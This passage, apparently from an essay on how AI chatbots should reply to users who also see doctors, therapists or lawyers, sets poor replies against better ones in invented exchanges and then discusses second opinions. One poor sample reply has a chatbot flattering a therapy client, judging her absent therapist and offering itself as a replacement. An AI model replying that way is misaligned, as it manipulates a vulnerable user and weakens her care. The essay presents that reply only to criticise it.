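A better one would be:

> Could you please call your doctor's surgery or a pharmacist today, rather than waiting for the appointment, to tell them which tablet you stopped and when, and ask whether to restart? Stopping some blood pressure drugs suddenly can be dangerous. If you get chest pain, faint or have trouble speaking, you need an ambulance. At the appointment, you could say, "I felt light-headed when I stood up, so I stopped my tablets on Monday." If your doctor doesn't know you stopped, they may see a high reading and raise the dose. You don't have to mention me.

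The poor reply includes a referral, but it advises her to ask before doing something she has already done. It also introduces the word "vertigo", which she did not use. The better reply covers the two weeks before the appointment, gives her a sentence to say to her doctor in her own terms, and explains why the doctor needs to hear it. Its last line removes a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to her blood pressure.

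### Illustration: a therapy client who uses the bot after every session

A client in this invented exchange goes over each therapy session with a chatbot the same evening. Tonight she writes that her therapist went quiet when she talked about her father, and that the chatbot is the only one who understands. A poor reply would be:

> You deserve a therapist who listens. Going silent at a moment like that was cold. I'm always here, so we can work through what she should have said.

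A better one would be:

> That silence sounds painful, especially after you told her something so hard. I've only heard about it from you, so I can't tell what she meant by it. We can talk about it now. We've gone over each of your last six sessions here, and she may not know that. Would you like to work out how to tell her about that and about how the silence felt? You could start with, "When you went quiet, I thought you were tired of me."

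The poor reply judges an absent person based on the user's hurt feelings and offers the chatbot as a replacement. The better reply makes the distinction Liu and Ishfaq recommend for AI, between validating an emotion and endorsing the user's interpretation of events.

It also encourages her to tell her therapist that she has been talking to an AI assistant, a detail the patient with the tablets could leave out. Her therapist may be planning sessions on the assumption that she thinks about them alone, and might want to know why she has already sorted through her most difficult feelings before she arrives. If she says no, the assistant should not raise the matter again for some weeks, because a reminder after every session would make her feel supervised. If she later says that her therapist mocks her, the assistant should stop directing her back to that therapist and help her find another one.

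### Illustration: a litigant about to paste in a lawyer's letter

In the third invented exchange, a man in the United States is suing his builder. He writes that he has a letter from his lawyer about a settlement offer and is going to paste it in to see whether she is right. A poor reply would be:

> I'm happy to check her reasoning if you paste the letter here. I'm not a lawyer, so I'd recommend consulting one about your case.

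A better one would be:

> I'd rather you didn't paste the letter yet. It's probably confidential between you and your lawyer, and sharing it with an AI service could weaken your right to keep it from the builder's side, though US courts haven't settled this. I suggest calling her first to ask whether you may use AI for this case, and which service. Until then, I can explain how settlement offers generally work, as long as you leave out her advice and the details of your dispute.

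The disclaimer in the poor reply is true but doesn't help him, since he already has a lawyer and is about to put her advice at risk. The better reply has to warn him before he pastes the letter because, under the reasoning in *Heppner*, sharing it may itself give up the privilege. Once he has pasted it, the assistant can only tell him to stop, keep the conversation and call his lawyer. The better reply also doesn't offer to draft questions about her advice, because the other side might be able to demand that draft too.

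This works only because he announced what he was going to do. Many people will paste the letter without saying so first, and a model cannot reply until they have sent it, so the app also has to include a warning. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, recommends clear guidance on what is safe to share, with examples of unsafe messages and cues that appear while people are using the chatbot. An app could similarly check legal documents for phrases such as "attorney-client privileged" and warn the user before they press send. The check would have to run on the user's own device, because otherwise the company would receive the letter before the user saw the warning.

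### When the professional may be wrong

When an assistant encourages users to talk to a professional, it should not take the professional's side. The man whose inherited fever went undiagnosed for three decades was right to keep looking. Rodman told Scientific American that language models, used appropriately, are "the best tools for patient empowerment ever invented". An assistant that answered every doubt with "trust your doctor" would lose much of that benefit, and users with good reason to doubt would soon stop listening to it.

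An assistant should be able to say plainly that a professional may have made a mistake and explain why, but it should be just as plain about what it has not seen. A doctor may have felt a lump or read a scan, and a lawyer may know that the judge has already rejected the argument the client found persuasive. Ramaswamy's patient had found a real procedure, but it did not suit him. Dale's experience suggests that an assistant should ask the user for missing information, such as a full list of medicines, before disagreeing with anyone.

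The user then needs a way to raise the point, such as asking the professional to explain their reasoning. A patient can ask, "What makes you think this is asthma, and what would make you consider something else?" A doctor with good reasons can answer that in a minute, whereas "ChatGPT says you're wrong" invites an argument about ChatGPT. Similarly, a client can ask her lawyer which facts make the case worth less than she had hoped.

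If the professional refuses to discuss it or the answer makes no sense, the assistant should help the user find someone else. It could explain how to ask for a referral to another specialist or look for a legal aid clinic. It could also list what the new professional needs, including the earlier diagnosis or advice, the test results and an account of anything the user has tried on her own. A second opinion costs money and may take months, so the assistant should also say which treatment or deadline can't wait for it.
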